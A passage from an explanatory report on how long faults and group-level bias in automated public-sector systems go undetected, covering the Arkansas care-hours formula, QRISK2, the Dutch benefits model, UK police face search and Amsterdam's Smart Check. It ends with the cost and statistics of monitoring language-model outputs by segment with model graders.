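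Incident reports also leave out failures that nobody has found, which makes the average delay before detection look too short. Suppose hidden faults take a year to find on average, with the same chance of discovery every month. Six months after a batch of them begins, engineers would have found 39%, with an average delay of under three months. Someone who read only the incident reports would think the company found its faults four times as fast as it does. Anthropic drew a similar inference from the contractor gap, writing that the discovery implied "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

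## Public-sector cases: coding errors that hit particular patients

Companies can keep incidents private, but courts and regulators can make public bodies or their suppliers account for them. Court and regulatory records describe two long-running faults that affected people with particular medical conditions. In 2016, Arkansas began allotting home care with a formula that mishandled cerebral palsy and diabetes. In England, a program used in doctors' surgeries miscalculated some patients' risk of heart disease from as early as 2009.

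Arkansas used fixed rules and the heart-risk calculator used a statistical formula, so neither tool was a language model, but the faults lasted for reasons that also apply to AI models. The software ran normally and produced believable numbers, most people's results were right, and apparently nobody routinely compared the results for each condition with a correct calculation. These tools are easier to check than a chatbot because each set of inputs has one right answer, so a second calculation is enough to label a result right or wrong.

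### How Arkansas turned answers into hours

The ARChoices programme pays for carers who help elderly and disabled people in Arkansas eat, wash and dress at home. It is part of Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, and had about 8,000 recipients, according to the Associated Press (2018). Nurses used to decide how many hours of care each person got, up to 56 a week for younger disabled adults and, in practice, 48 for people aged 65 and over.

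In January 2016, the Arkansas Department of Human Services replaced the nurses' judgement with a method called Resource Utilization Groups:

1. A nurse visits once a year and asks 286 questions, according to a 2021 Guardian article in the AI Incident Database. Many answers are scores, from 0 for "independent" to 6 for "total dependence".
2. A program takes about 60 of the answers. They include diagnoses, treatments such as dialysis, and how much help the person needs to eat or use the toilet.
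3. A flowchart uses these answers to put the person into one of 23 groups.
4. Each group has a fixed number of hours, which the nurse can't change.

For some people, scoring three instead of four on a single item meant losing dozens of hours a month. The state itself chose the hours for each group and admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind them, according to *ARChoices*, a briefing by Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented many of the recipients.

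The state's software vendor installed a version of the flowchart that left out diabetes, and it coded cerebral palsy incorrectly. Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who helped develop the method, later told the state that the diabetes omission had negatively affected about 19% of recipients, or roughly 1,500 people. The cerebral palsy error gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. The Markup (2020) gives a lower total, reporting that the two errors together reduced hours for hundreds of people.

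Fries did not consider the diabetes omission an error. New York uses the same version, and he called the choice between the two versions very marginal, although his report found that the other matched Arkansas slightly better. The vendor's president said the company had believed it was using the right version, but called the cerebral palsy problem "an error on our part".

In Arkansas, a much larger, deliberate change hid a fault that affected 19% of people, which is too many for dilution to hide. In May 2016, the department found that 47% of recipients, about 4,000 people, had lost hours of care under the new method. It had expected changes because it considered the method more objective than the nurses, so a cut caused by a missing diagnosis looked just like an intended one. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32 although her condition had not improved, and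 neither she nor the assessor could tell why.

The department also had no figures that might have revealed a pattern. It told a court that it did not regularly count how many people lost hours, and it released no data on which groups of people lost the most hours.

### One recalculation in a courtroom

Legal Aid sued in federal court on May 2, 2016, on behalf of Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, and Ethel Jacobs, an elderly woman. The lawyers did not yet know about the miscoded conditions. They argued that the state had not properly told people about the new method and that nobody could effectively challenge its results.

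At the trial, on October 26–28, Legal Aid's lawyer, Kevin De Liban, asked Fries to work out Jacobs's group from her assessment. Fries's result differed from that of the state's software. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation and said the state would restore Jacobs's hours. The admission came almost ten months after the state began using the method. The cerebral palsy mistake seems to have been discovered later in the dispute.

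Jacobs won because the state had given her inadequate notice, but she lost her claim that the method lacked clear standards, according to the judgment in *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (Justia, 2016). Seven recipients then sued in state court, saying the method had cut their hours by 43% on average. On May 14, 2018, a judge barred the state from using the method for anyone because the department had not properly announced the change when it made the rule.

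Neither ruling required the state to calculate correctly. In December 2017, more than a year after the trial, one official believed that the state still wasn't counting diabetes. The state court lifted its ban once the department had adopted the rule properly, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The ban also harmed some people who were waiting for the state to award their hours. Legislators heard in September 2018 that some of them had gone into institutions, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported.

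### Seven years of wrong heart-risk scores

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years. It uses age, blood pressure, smoking, other measurements and certain diagnoses. Doctors use the score to decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. Until 2014, English guidance recommended considering statins at a risk of 20%. The threshold has been 10% since then.

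General practitioners (GPs) record diagnoses as clinical codes. The QRISK2 calculator used the Read 2 code set, while SystmOne, a record system made by the company TPP, used CTV3. To fill in the calculator from a patient's record, the software had to translate one set into the other. According to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016), TPP said that some codes had been missing from the calculator before it became part of SystmOne, and that translation errors then made the problem worse.

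When a coding error drops a diagnosis, the calculator treats the patient as not having the condition. Suppose the condition multiplies the yearly risk by 1.4, and a patient's true ten-year risk is 12%. Without the diagnosis, the score is about 9%. The doctor sees a plausible score just under the 10% threshold and has no reason to offer a statin.

The formula was sound, but the scores went wrong when SystmOne took the details from a patient's record. NHS England explained in a letter to practices, published in Pulse's *In full*, that doctors who cleared the form and typed in the patient's details got the right score. The online calculator was also right. A test that used only typed-in details would therefore not have revealed the fault.

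Official statements don't list the conditions that the faulty codes affected, but several diagnoses in QRISK2 are rare enough that losing them would not change an average. Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and rheumatoid arthritis each affect under 1% of people in the United Kingdom. *Survival Benefits of Statins for Primary Prevention* assumed that nobody in its sample had either condition, because the effect on QRISK2 across the population was minimal. That assumption was safe for a population study, but the difference it ignored might decide an individual patient's treatment.

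TPP noticed the fault in April 2016, but the official statements don't explain how. The company switched the calculator off in May at the direction of the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). TPP corrected the translation in June, and outside bodies helped check the result. Scores could have been wrong as far back as 2009, so the fault may have lasted about seven years.

### The review of 270,000 patients

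TPP put the number of patients affected by the fault at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. The MHRA (2016) called this "a limited number of patients" and judged the overall risk low. That description is fair as a share of patients, since an English practice usually has several thousand, but the total was still large.

GPs began with the patients most likely to have missed a statin they needed. The first lists went back only to October 2015, and longer ones followed. Many patients needed only a check of their records or a phone call. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017) let practices claim £6.50 per affected patient, paid by TPP, and gave them until October 31, 2017, to start any new treatment. Claims for all 270,000 patients would have totaled about £1.8 million. There appears to be no published total of completed reviews.

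There is no good estimate of the harm either. NHS England reported that the average gap between old and new scores was fairly small, but a small average gap is possible even with large errors in a few patients. TPP expected only a "handful" of patients to need to see their GP because the error had pushed their score across a treatment threshold. If that meant two per practice, the total would be 5,200 people. TPP had an interest in a low figure, and doctors' representatives expected more consultations than it did.

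The recalculation could not show the fault's effect because it used each patient's latest records. Someone who scored 8% in 2010 and 13% in 2016 might have had a wrong score the first time, or might simply have been six years older. To measure the effect, investigators would have had to run the 2010 data through the corrected calculator, then find out which patients missed a statin and later had a heart attack.

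Some patients probably escaped harm because their doctors did not rely on the calculator. *Factors predicting statin prescribing for primary prevention* found that a recorded QRISK2 score was the strongest predictor of whether a patient got a statin, but that most cholesterol tests were not followed by a recorded score.

### Which checks would have found the faults

The table shows estimates of how soon four kinds of check could have found each fault. The Arkansas figures are for the cerebral palsy mistake. They are based on the assumptions that it affected 300 of 8,000 people and that nurses spread their yearly visits evenly, and so reassessed about 25 of the 300 each month.

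| Check | Arkansas | QRISK2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases for each condition | Before launch | Before launch |
| Recalculating random records | About 60 records, or within a week | About 230 records, or two days' work |
| Monitoring outcomes by diagnosis | Seven weeks | 18 months, with national data |
| Counting appeals by diagnosis | Seven years | Never |
| What happened | Ten months for diabetes, apparently longer for cerebral palsy | About seven years |

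A test case here is an invented patient whose correct result is already known. For Arkansas, a tester could have entered the same assessment with and without cerebral palsy and checked the resulting groups against the official flowchart. This would have taken several pairs of assessments, because a diagnosis affects the group only in combination with certain other answers. For QRISK2, testers would have needed one patient for each code, because a condition can have many codes and testing only the most common one would have missed a fault in the others.

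The expected results must also come from the right source. The Arkansas vendor believed it had the correct flowchart, so test cases written from that flowchart would have passed, and a second program built from it would also have left out diabetes. Only someone who knew which version the state was supposed to have could have caught the mistake.

Independent recalculation needs little data because the same inputs should always give the same score, so a single unexplained mismatch proves that something is wrong. The diabetes omission affected 19% of people, so 11 random records would have had a 90% chance of including an affected person. For the cerebral palsy mistake, the same chance would have required about 60 records. If 1% of QRISK2 scores were wrong, it would have required about 230. Typing those patients' details into the online calculator would have taken under 12 hours at three minutes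 each.

Researchers already check risk calculators this way. *whoishRisk* describes software that calculates another heart-risk score. Its developers compared its results with those of an older program for every possible combination of risk factors. For *Relationship between combat-related traumatic injury and its severity to predicted cardiovascular disease*, researchers calculated scores in bulk with QRISK2's successor, QRISK3, and checked a random sample against scores they had worked out by hand.

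Both checks could have missed the SystmOne fault, because they start from data that researchers have already put into the right form, and TPP's arithmetic could have passed. To find a translation error, the second calculation has to start from the patient's original record. Ardens, a company that supplies software templates to GPs, has since cited the 2016 incident as a reason for caution about calculating QRISK3 inside record systems. Typing the details in separately avoids translation errors but takes time and risks typing mistakes.

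An operator can't check a chatbot's answer by recalculating it this way, because a question may have many good answers. But much of the software around a language model follows fixed rules, such as the code that chooses a server or copies a patient's diagnoses into the prompt. If a faulty translation table changed those diagnoses, a medical chatbot could give fluent advice for the wrong conditions. Comparing the diagnoses in the prompt with those in the original record would catch the fault without anyone judging the advice.

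Monitoring outcomes by diagnosis takes longer. Suppose the mistake raised the share of people with cerebral palsy who lost hours from 47% to 80%. To have a 90% chance of detecting that change, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, the state would have needed about 40 reassessments of people with cerebral palsy, or seven weeks' worth. It already had the diagnoses because its nurses asked about them. But the new method was meant to move hours from some people to others, so officials could have explained the difference as policy, and someone would still have had to recalculate a few cases to show that it was a mistake.

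QRISK2 predicts heart attacks and strokes, which take years to appear. Detecting the gap between a score of 9% and a true risk of 12% takes roughly 15,000 patient-years of follow-up. A practice with 20 affected patients would need about 750 years. A national register with 10,000 could do it in 18 months, provided the analysis used the diagnoses in the original records. An analysis using the translated codes would count the affected patients among people without the condition and miss the fault.

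Sometimes a simple count is enough to detect a failure. In July 2018, a UK government statement disclosed another fault in TPP's system, which had failed to pass on 150,000 patients' objections to the sharing of their health data (Parallel Parliament (2018)). Some of the objections dated from March 2015. Patients could not easily have noticed the fault, but comparing the number of objections recorded in GP practices with the number received centrally should have revealed it within days, as with Anthropic's missing filter.

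### Appeals and lawsuits as alarms

Patients with a wrong heart-risk score had no decision to appeal and no way to know the score was wrong. Arkansas recipients knew at once that they had lost hours, and could ask for a hearing. By De Liban's account, 196 people had appealed at one point and only nine had won, mostly Legal Aid clients who argued on procedural grounds.

If the 196 were typical recipients, the diabetes omission had hurt about 37 of them, though an official might have concluded from the figures above that the method was about 95% accurate. People at a hearing could dispute an answer the nurse had recorded or say that the hours were too few, but hardly anyone could have argued that the software was wrong. Senior department staff testified that they did not understand the algorithm and knew of nobody in the department who could explain it.

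The 196 people who appealed were about 5% of the 4,000 who lost hours. People who appealed within ten days could keep their old hours until the hearing, but if they lost, they owed the state for the extra care. At a 5% appeal rate, people with cerebral palsy would have filed about 0.6 appeals a month without the coding error that affected them, and about one a month with it. Detecting that difference would have taken about seven years. Even if a fifth of the people who lost hours had appealed, it would have taken almost two years.

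Appeals are much more useful for choosing which cases to recalculate. An expert who recalculated the first 11 appealed cases by hand would have had about a 90% chance of finding someone affected by the diabetes omission, and probably a higher chance, because people with unexplained cuts have more reason to appeal. After finding an error, the state could also have searched for everyone else with the same diagnosis. In internal emails about the cerebral palsy mistake, some officials instead suggested that people who had not appealed had given up their right to contest the cut, though another argued for compensating them.

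Lawsuits are slow, but they can force an operator to explain a system that its customers can't inspect. In the federal case, the court awarded Legal Aid $83,787.30, including payment for 378.9 hours of lawyers' time, according to Justia. That is an expensive way to discover a fault that Fries exposed by working through one assessment. Discovery also depended on people finding a lawyer. Legal Aid had heard from about 100 people in a year, or one in 40 of those who had lost hours.

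Arkansas replaced the method in 2019. The new system found 30% of people on the programme ineligible for any care, and many lost their care before they could appeal, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from De Liban's later organisation, TechTonic Justice. Legal Aid had warned the state more than 20 times that this was illegal. In August 2023, the state agreed to pay $460,000 to settle a lawsuit over the cuts and to change its procedures (Legal Aid of Arkansas, *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care*, 2023).

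## Public-sector cases: unequal error rates that were measured late

In Arkansas and in the English heart-risk case, recalculating one affected record was enough to prove a fault. Risk scores and face searches are harder to check because they make some mistakes in every group. If a tax office investigates one honest parent, that shows only that its system is imperfect. Finding out whether the system makes more mistakes with some groups requires comparing error rates between groups.

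The Dutch tax authority first made that comparison between groups more than six years after it began using its model. In the UK, police leaders knew the result for over a year before the government published it. Amsterdam compared groups before its system processed any live applications.

### The Dutch benefits model

The Dutch tax authority pays benefits towards rent and childcare. From April 2013 to November 2019, it used a model to choose which applications its staff should check. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the finance ministry to parliament, explains the procedure. Each month, the model gave every pending decision a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Staff checked as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. New applicants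 got no money until the check was over, which sometimes took months, and people who already received a benefit had to wait for any increase.

One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The tax authority included it partly because a criminal group had recently claimed benefits in the names of Bulgarians, and partly because staff had found more mistakes in applications from foreigners. The model was trained on thousands of past applications that staff had marked right or wrong, and not having Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Nationality alone could not trigger a check, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022).

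The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, began investigating after a tip in April 2017. That July, the tax authority told the regulator that nationality was not a criterion for extra checks. In April 2019, the director of the benefits division admitted that this was not entirely correct. In July 2020, the regulator's report *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* found that using nationality in the model had been unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners with a valid residence permit can have the same right to childcare benefit as Dutch citizens, so checking residence status would have been more accurate and less intrusive. The regulator could document the practice only from March 2016 to October 2018, although the tax authority said it had begun in 2013.

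The size of the gap became public in April 2022. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* found that foreigners made up 21% of the people the model selected for childcare benefit checks but 4% of all recipients. For rent benefit, the figures were 31% and 7%. In both schemes, a foreigner was therefore about six times as likely as a Dutch citizen to face a check.

A gap this large is easy to detect. If foreigners make up 4% of recipients but 21% of those selected, a test with a 0.1% false-alarm rate has a 90% chance of detecting the difference after about 60 selected applications. The model selected about 360 childcare applications in an average month. The tax authority also had everyone's nationality on file, because the model used it.

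### Why the tax authority's own checks missed it

According to the ministry, the tax authority's evaluation of the model covered whether the software worked, how staff handled the selected cases and how much money the checks brought in. Staff cut or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of the selected cases. The model looked very successful by that measure, but a high rate doesn't show whether the selection was fair.

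The staff who checked applications couldn't have noticed a pattern in the reasons for the model's scores either, because they saw neither the scores nor the reasons. A deputy ombudsman had questioned the nationality input in 2013 and, after hearing the tax authority's explanation, replied that the rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice. Comparing the groups would have shown whether they were. The ministry says staff began examining the model's output as a whole in 2018, but did so properly only in late 2019, when an outside advisory committee asked questions.

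By then, the tax authority had removed nationality from the childcare model because it no longer helped predict mistakes. Removing it changed little. According to the committee's figures, foreigners still made up 21.2% of the 1,000 highest-scoring childcare applications in one month of 2019, compared with 4.5% of the rest. Other inputs carried much of the same information. One was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which the tax authority had included to work out how long someone had lived in the country. Half of the people selected for childcare checks had a number no more than two years old, while the median age of the number among all recipients was 28 years. Income and family situation probably mattered too, since 82.3% of the top 1,000 had a family income below €20,000, compared with 7.3% of the rest.

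However, a model can select one group more often without having a higher error rate for that group. Poorer families receive the largest benefits, so their mistakes can cost the most, and the ministry argues that this explains part of the gap in selection. To measure unfairness directly, the tax authority would have needed each group's false positive rate, which is the share of people with correct applications whom the model selected.

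The available labels are poor evidence for this. When an applicant didn't send a document, or the tax authority lost it, staff could wrongly cut the benefit, and the case then looked like a correct prediction. The model also learned from the cases it had selected, which could have reinforced its errors. But the ministry says nationality lost influence in the model as staff checked more foreigners and found their applications correct. That took more than five years, and many of these applicants had to wait for their money.

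Random checks would have provided cleaner labels, and the tax authority did make some. But a random sample of 1,000 childcare applications would include only about 40 from foreigners. If 20% of those contained mistakes, chance alone would typically move the measured rate by about six percentage points. The tax authority would have had to deliberately sample more applications from foreigners, as with the labelling quotas described earlier, without letting the extra checks delay anyone's payment.

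*Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), by the Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service, concluded that flaws in this kind of risk-based checking had made certain groups more likely to be identified as potential fraudsters, violating their rights to privacy and equal treatment. It criticized the model for, among other things, lacking any statistical correction for bias.

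A government follow-up that December, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), examined whether staff had treated the model's selections more harshly than other cases. It compared 1,200 applications selected by the model with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that they had. The finding is reassuring about the staff but provides little evidence about the model. The tax authority also considered the comparison cases high-risk, one of the two comparison groups turned out to be unsuitable, and the researchers did not judge whether the model had been right to select anyone.

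The model was also only one part of the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly treated parents as fraudsters and demanded large repayments. Of the roughly 80,000 people the model selected, about 5,500 are officially recognised as victims. Being selected was especially harmful because the rules were so strict that a family could lose its whole benefit over a small mistake.

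### Face searches by UK police

UK police can compare a picture of a suspect, such as a still from a security camera, with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The software gives each comparison a similarity score and shows the officer the photographs that score above a threshold.

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test the software and published the results on December 4 in its *Summary* (2025). The laboratory measured the false positive identification rate, which is the share of searches that return a match even though the person is not in the database. Quinn reported for the news site DIGIT that, at a low threshold, the rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. The software also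 misidentified women at significantly higher rates than it did white men.

An overall average would have made the software look very accurate. Suppose police run 10,000 searches for people who are not in the database, of whom 8,500 are white, 1,000 Asian and 500 Black. They would get about 71 false matches, an overall rate of 0.7%. About 95% of those matches would come from the 15% of searches that were for Asian or Black people.

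This gap was also easy to detect, given suitable photographs. At a false match rate of 5.5%, a test with 70 photographs of Black people who are not in the database has a 90% chance of producing at least two false matches. If the normal rate is 0.04%, that many would be very unlikely to happen by chance.

Police leaders had known of the bias since September 2024, when they learned the results of an earlier review by the same laboratory, according to DESIblitz. The Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* on December 5, 2025 that it had heard about the bias only the week before, and was disappointed given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

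### False matches against leads

Police leaders could reduce the bias by raising the match threshold, without buying new software. Strangers' faces rarely reach a high similarity score, so a higher threshold removes most false matches. It also removes some correct ones, especially when the picture is blurred or old. Police raised the threshold and later returned it to its earlier level. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reported that forces had successfully lobbied for the biased version after complaining that the more accurate one produced fewer potential suspects.

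The complaint is about a real drawback. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the 71 false matches in the example to five, but also cuts correct matches in other searches from 3,000 to 2,000. Police would lose about 15 correct leads for every false match they avoided. Some of those leads might have solved serious crimes, and a false match does not automatically lead to an arrest, because an officer is supposed to compare the faces before doing anything else.

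The lost leads would concern crimes against people of every ethnicity, but nearly all the false matches would involve Asian or Black people. An officer's check also gives the least protection where the software has failed, because faces that the software confuses may look alike to an officer too.

The number of potential suspects is also a bad measure of what police lose. It counts false matches as successes, so removing them looks like a decline in performance. In the example, the number drops from 3,071 to 2,005, but those totals don't show how many of the suspects removed were the right person. To find out, police would have to record the outcome of each match. They could then compare the number of useful leads lost with the number of wrong people spared in each group.

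A different threshold for each ethnic group could even out the false matches while losing fewer leads. But the software or an officer would first have to guess the ethnicity of the person in the picture, and police would then be openly applying different standards to different groups.

Better software could reduce both problems. The Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. But a small test could easily miss even a tenfold difference. If the false match rate were 0.04% for one group and 0.4% for another, a test would need more than 3,000 searches per group for a 90% chance of finding a significant difference. The operator should therefore publish the range of differences that the test can't rule out, as well as whether it found a significant one.

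The government published the results alongside a consultation on police use of face recognition, according to the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC, 2025). It was also preparing to use live face recognition cameras across the country and to search passport and immigration records. At that scale, a small difference in false match rates would affect many more people.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

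Amsterdam's Smart Check was meant to identify social assistance applications that needed further investigation. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) reports that the city thought it could break a decade-long trend of discriminatory algorithms. Other public bodies had done much less. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias.

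Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine that used 15 pieces of information about each application. This type of model adds up a separate contribution from each input, so staff can see how much each one raised or lowered the score. The City of Amsterdam listed the system in a public register and analysed its bias by age, country of birth and nationality, among other traits. It did not use nationality as an input, whereas the tax authority had used nationality in its model but left it out of its evaluations.

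The first tests found bias. According to The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam’s AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a blog post, the model unfairly targeted migrants and men. The city responded by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. In a standard version of the method, each case gets this weight:

weight = how common the outcome is overall ÷ how common it is in that person's group

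Suppose past investigations found a problem in 50% of migrants' cases, 30% of other people's and 38% overall. Migrants' cases get a weight of 0.76 (0.38 ÷ 0.50) if a problem was found and 1.24 (0.62 ÷ 0.50) if not. For everyone else, the weights are 1.27 if a problem was found and 0.89 if not. After weighting, both groups have a problem rate of 38%, so the model can no longer learn from these data that migrants as a group are riskier.

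The city then tried the revised model on live applications. Some bias remained, including against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund's account of a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The blog post adds that the model now also targeted Dutch nationals, so the bias had reversed for both nationality and sex.

This can happen because past investigations are not a random sample of applicants, so a correction that fits them may be too strong or too weak for new applicants. Correcting for one trait can also change the balance of scores on another. If most of the migrants in the old cases were men, giving less weight to migrants' problem cases would lower men's scores and leave women's relatively high.

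A model can also be fair by one measure and unfair by another. If the groups have different rates of real problems, simple arithmetic links the measures:

false positive rate = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × share of problems caught

Here p is the share of the group's applications with a real problem, and precision is the share of flagged applications that have one. Suppose the model has a precision of 50% and catches 60% of problems in both groups. If 20% of one group's applications have a problem and 10% of the other's do, the false positive rates are 15% and 6.7%. A flag is equally reliable for both groups, but an honest applicant in the first group is more than twice as likely to be flagged. Reweighting can't remove this conflict, so a city has to decide which kind of equality matters most.

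Unequal error rates are also harder to detect in small groups. A trial needs about 1,200 honest applicants in each group to distinguish a false positive rate of 20% from one of 15%, with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% chance of detection. That may be feasible for men and women, but for a nationality that makes up 2% of applicants, it would take about 60,000 honest applicants in total. Staff also have to investigate some unflagged applications at random, because otherwise nobody knows how many honest applicants the model correctly did not flag.

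The city concluded from the pilot that the system was still not fair and effective, and scrapped it. Unfairness was therefore not the only reason, and the city might have found it harder to give up a model that saved a lot of money. But the comparison between groups reached people who could stop the project while it was still a trial. Outsiders could also examine the comparison, because the city later gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how it had evaluated real applicants.

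Police leaders in the UK also had a comparison by group, but by then forces depended on the software and could cite the leads they would lose. A limit on the gap in error rates between groups is easier to agree before launch, when no one depends on the software yet.

### Comparing groups when nobody recorded the trait

All three comparisons depended on knowing which group each person belonged to. An operator that never recorded this can still estimate the gap in error rates using proxies, surveys or linked records, but each method adds errors to the estimate, and these are worst for small groups.

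A proxy is recorded information that correlates with the missing trait. A common method in the United States estimates ethnicity from surname and address. Suppose a group makes up 5% of the population, 40% of people with a certain surname, and 20% of the residents of a certain district. For a user with that surname who lives in that district, the surname alone gives odds of 0.4 ÷ 0.6, or 0.67, of belonging to the group. The group's odds in the district (0.2 ÷ 0.8) are 4.75 times its odds in the whole population (0.05 ÷ 0.95), so the combined odds are about 3.2, a probability of 76%. The calculation assumes that, within each group, people with different surnames are equally likely to live in the district.

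Even a good proxy for a small group can select mostly conversations from outside it. In the running example, suppose a proxy recognises 80% of the broken segment's 5,000 daily conversations and wrongly includes 1% of the others. It selects 4,000 conversations from the segment and 9,950 from everyone else. The failure rate among the selected conversations is 3.1% instead of 6%, so detecting the fault takes about 3,500 labels instead of 410.

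An operator who knows how often the proxy is wrong can correct for this. In the example, the selected conversations fail 1.14 percentage points more often than the rest. Dividing that figure by 0.286, the difference between the segment's share of the selected conversations and its share of the rest, recovers the true gap of four points. But the correction also multiplies the chance error by 3.5, and it works only if the proxy's mistakes are unrelated to the failures. Often they are related. If a fault mainly affects people who write in a dialect, and those people also live in the districts the proxy relies on, the corrected gap will be too large.

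Nationality was a poor proxy for ethnic origin in the Dutch scandal. In parliamentary questions, members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, cited an analysis of the affected parents by the national statistics office. People of Surinamese origin were victims 22 times as often as people without a migration background, people of Turkish origin eight times as often, and people of Moroccan origin six times as often. Most Dutch people of Surinamese origin have only Dutch nationality, so a comparison by nationality would have counted them in the majority group. These ratios cover the whole scandal, and the risk model may account for only part of them.

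Asking users directly avoids guessing, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose 6% of a segment's users get a bad answer, and those users are half as likely as the others to fill in a survey. The survey would then show a failure rate of 3.1%. If annoyed users are more likely to reply, the survey rate will be too high. Careless answers also matter more for small groups. If a segment contains 0.5% of users and 1% of everyone else selects it by mistake, those people will outnumber its real members by about two to one.

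With linked records, another organisation that already records the trait, such as a statistics office, matches its data to the operator's and returns only totals, so the operator never sees any individual's ethnicity. The match can fail for people who have moved recently or whose names have several spellings, and the system may work worst for these same people. If the office can't match a fifth of the segment, and the failure rate is 12% for that fifth and 4.5% for the rest, the linked data will show a rate of 4.5% instead of the true 6%.

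Linking only the failures reduces the number of people whose traits the statistics office has to look up. In the running example, the segment accounts for 0.5% of conversations but 1.5% of failures. If the operator already has a reliable estimate of the 0.5%, about 1,850 failed conversations give a 90% chance of detecting the difference at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. The operator would still have to label about 92,000 random conversations to find that many failures, but the office would look up the traits of at most 1,850 people.

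## What monitoring by segment costs

When the running example's 10,000 labels a day are spread over 1,000 equal, non-overlapping segments, the single test takes about six weeks in each. Collecting 50 labels a day from each segment would cut that to about eight days but require 50,000 labels a day in total.

### Labels

Suppose a model grader reads 3,000 tokens per conversation, including its instructions, and writes 200. Anthropic launched its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. At those prices, labeling one conversation costs 0.4 cents. A person who takes five minutes per conversation and earns $30 an hour costs $2.50 per label.

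| Labels per day | Model grader, per year | Human reviewers, per year |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $14,600 | $9.1 million |
| 50,000 | $73,000 | $46 million |
| 1,000,000 (all traffic) | $1.5 million | $913 million |

Labeling 50,000 conversations a day by hand would take about 520 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day of the year. A model grader produces the same labels for less than one engineer's salary.

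Monitoring takes fewer labels when segments overlap, because one label can count for several of them. For example, a conversation in Welsh, held on a phone and handled by a particular type of server, belongs to three segments. If each conversation belonged to an average of five of the 1,000 segments, and the segments were equal in size, the original 10,000 random labels would already supply about 50 for each segment.

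Model graders are cheap enough that buying more labels can make up for their random mistakes. The error-prone judge described earlier made detection take about four times as long. Buying four times as many labels from it would cost 80 cents per segment per day, compared with $125 for 50 human labels. But more labels don't help if the judge can't detect the errors that affect a segment.

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that when GPT-4 chose the better of two answers, it agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. LLM judges do worse across languages. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested whether five models gave consistent judgements in 25 languages. Average agreement was about 0.3 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and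 it was especially poor in languages with little training data. Larger models weren't reliably more consistent.

Today's models may do better, but the 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues still reports only weak evidence on how well model graders agree with users and experts.

A high agreement rate can also be misleading. If 2% of answers are bad, a judge that passes everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 98% of the time. The operator needs to know how many bad answers the judge misses, but a random sample contains few bad answers. Finding 50 in a healthy segment takes about 2,500 human labels, or $6,250. Doing this for all 1,000 segments would cost $6.25 million, 86 times the judge's annual bill. An operator could afford to audit a few segments this way, and the audit would be most useful where the judge is likely to be weak, such as in less common languages.

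### False alarms and tired staff

Each alert also takes staff time. If an engineer needs two hours to investigate each alert, the 30 false alarms a month from 1,000 daily tests take 60 hours. At $100 an hour, that is $72,000 a year, about as much as the model's labels cost.

A stricter threshold would almost eliminate these false alarms but raise the number of labels per test from 410 to 740. To keep the eight-day wait, the operator would have to buy about 90,000 labels a day instead of 50,000. With a model grader, the extra labels would cost $58,000 a year, slightly less than the investigations they replace. With human reviewers, they would cost $36.5 million a year.

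The larger risk is that staff stop taking alerts seriously when only 3% of them are real. Prescribing software records whether a doctor accepts or overrides each warning, so hospitals have measured how often staff ignore alerts. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 17 papers and found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably correct, since a doctor may already know about a drug interaction and have a good reason to accept it.

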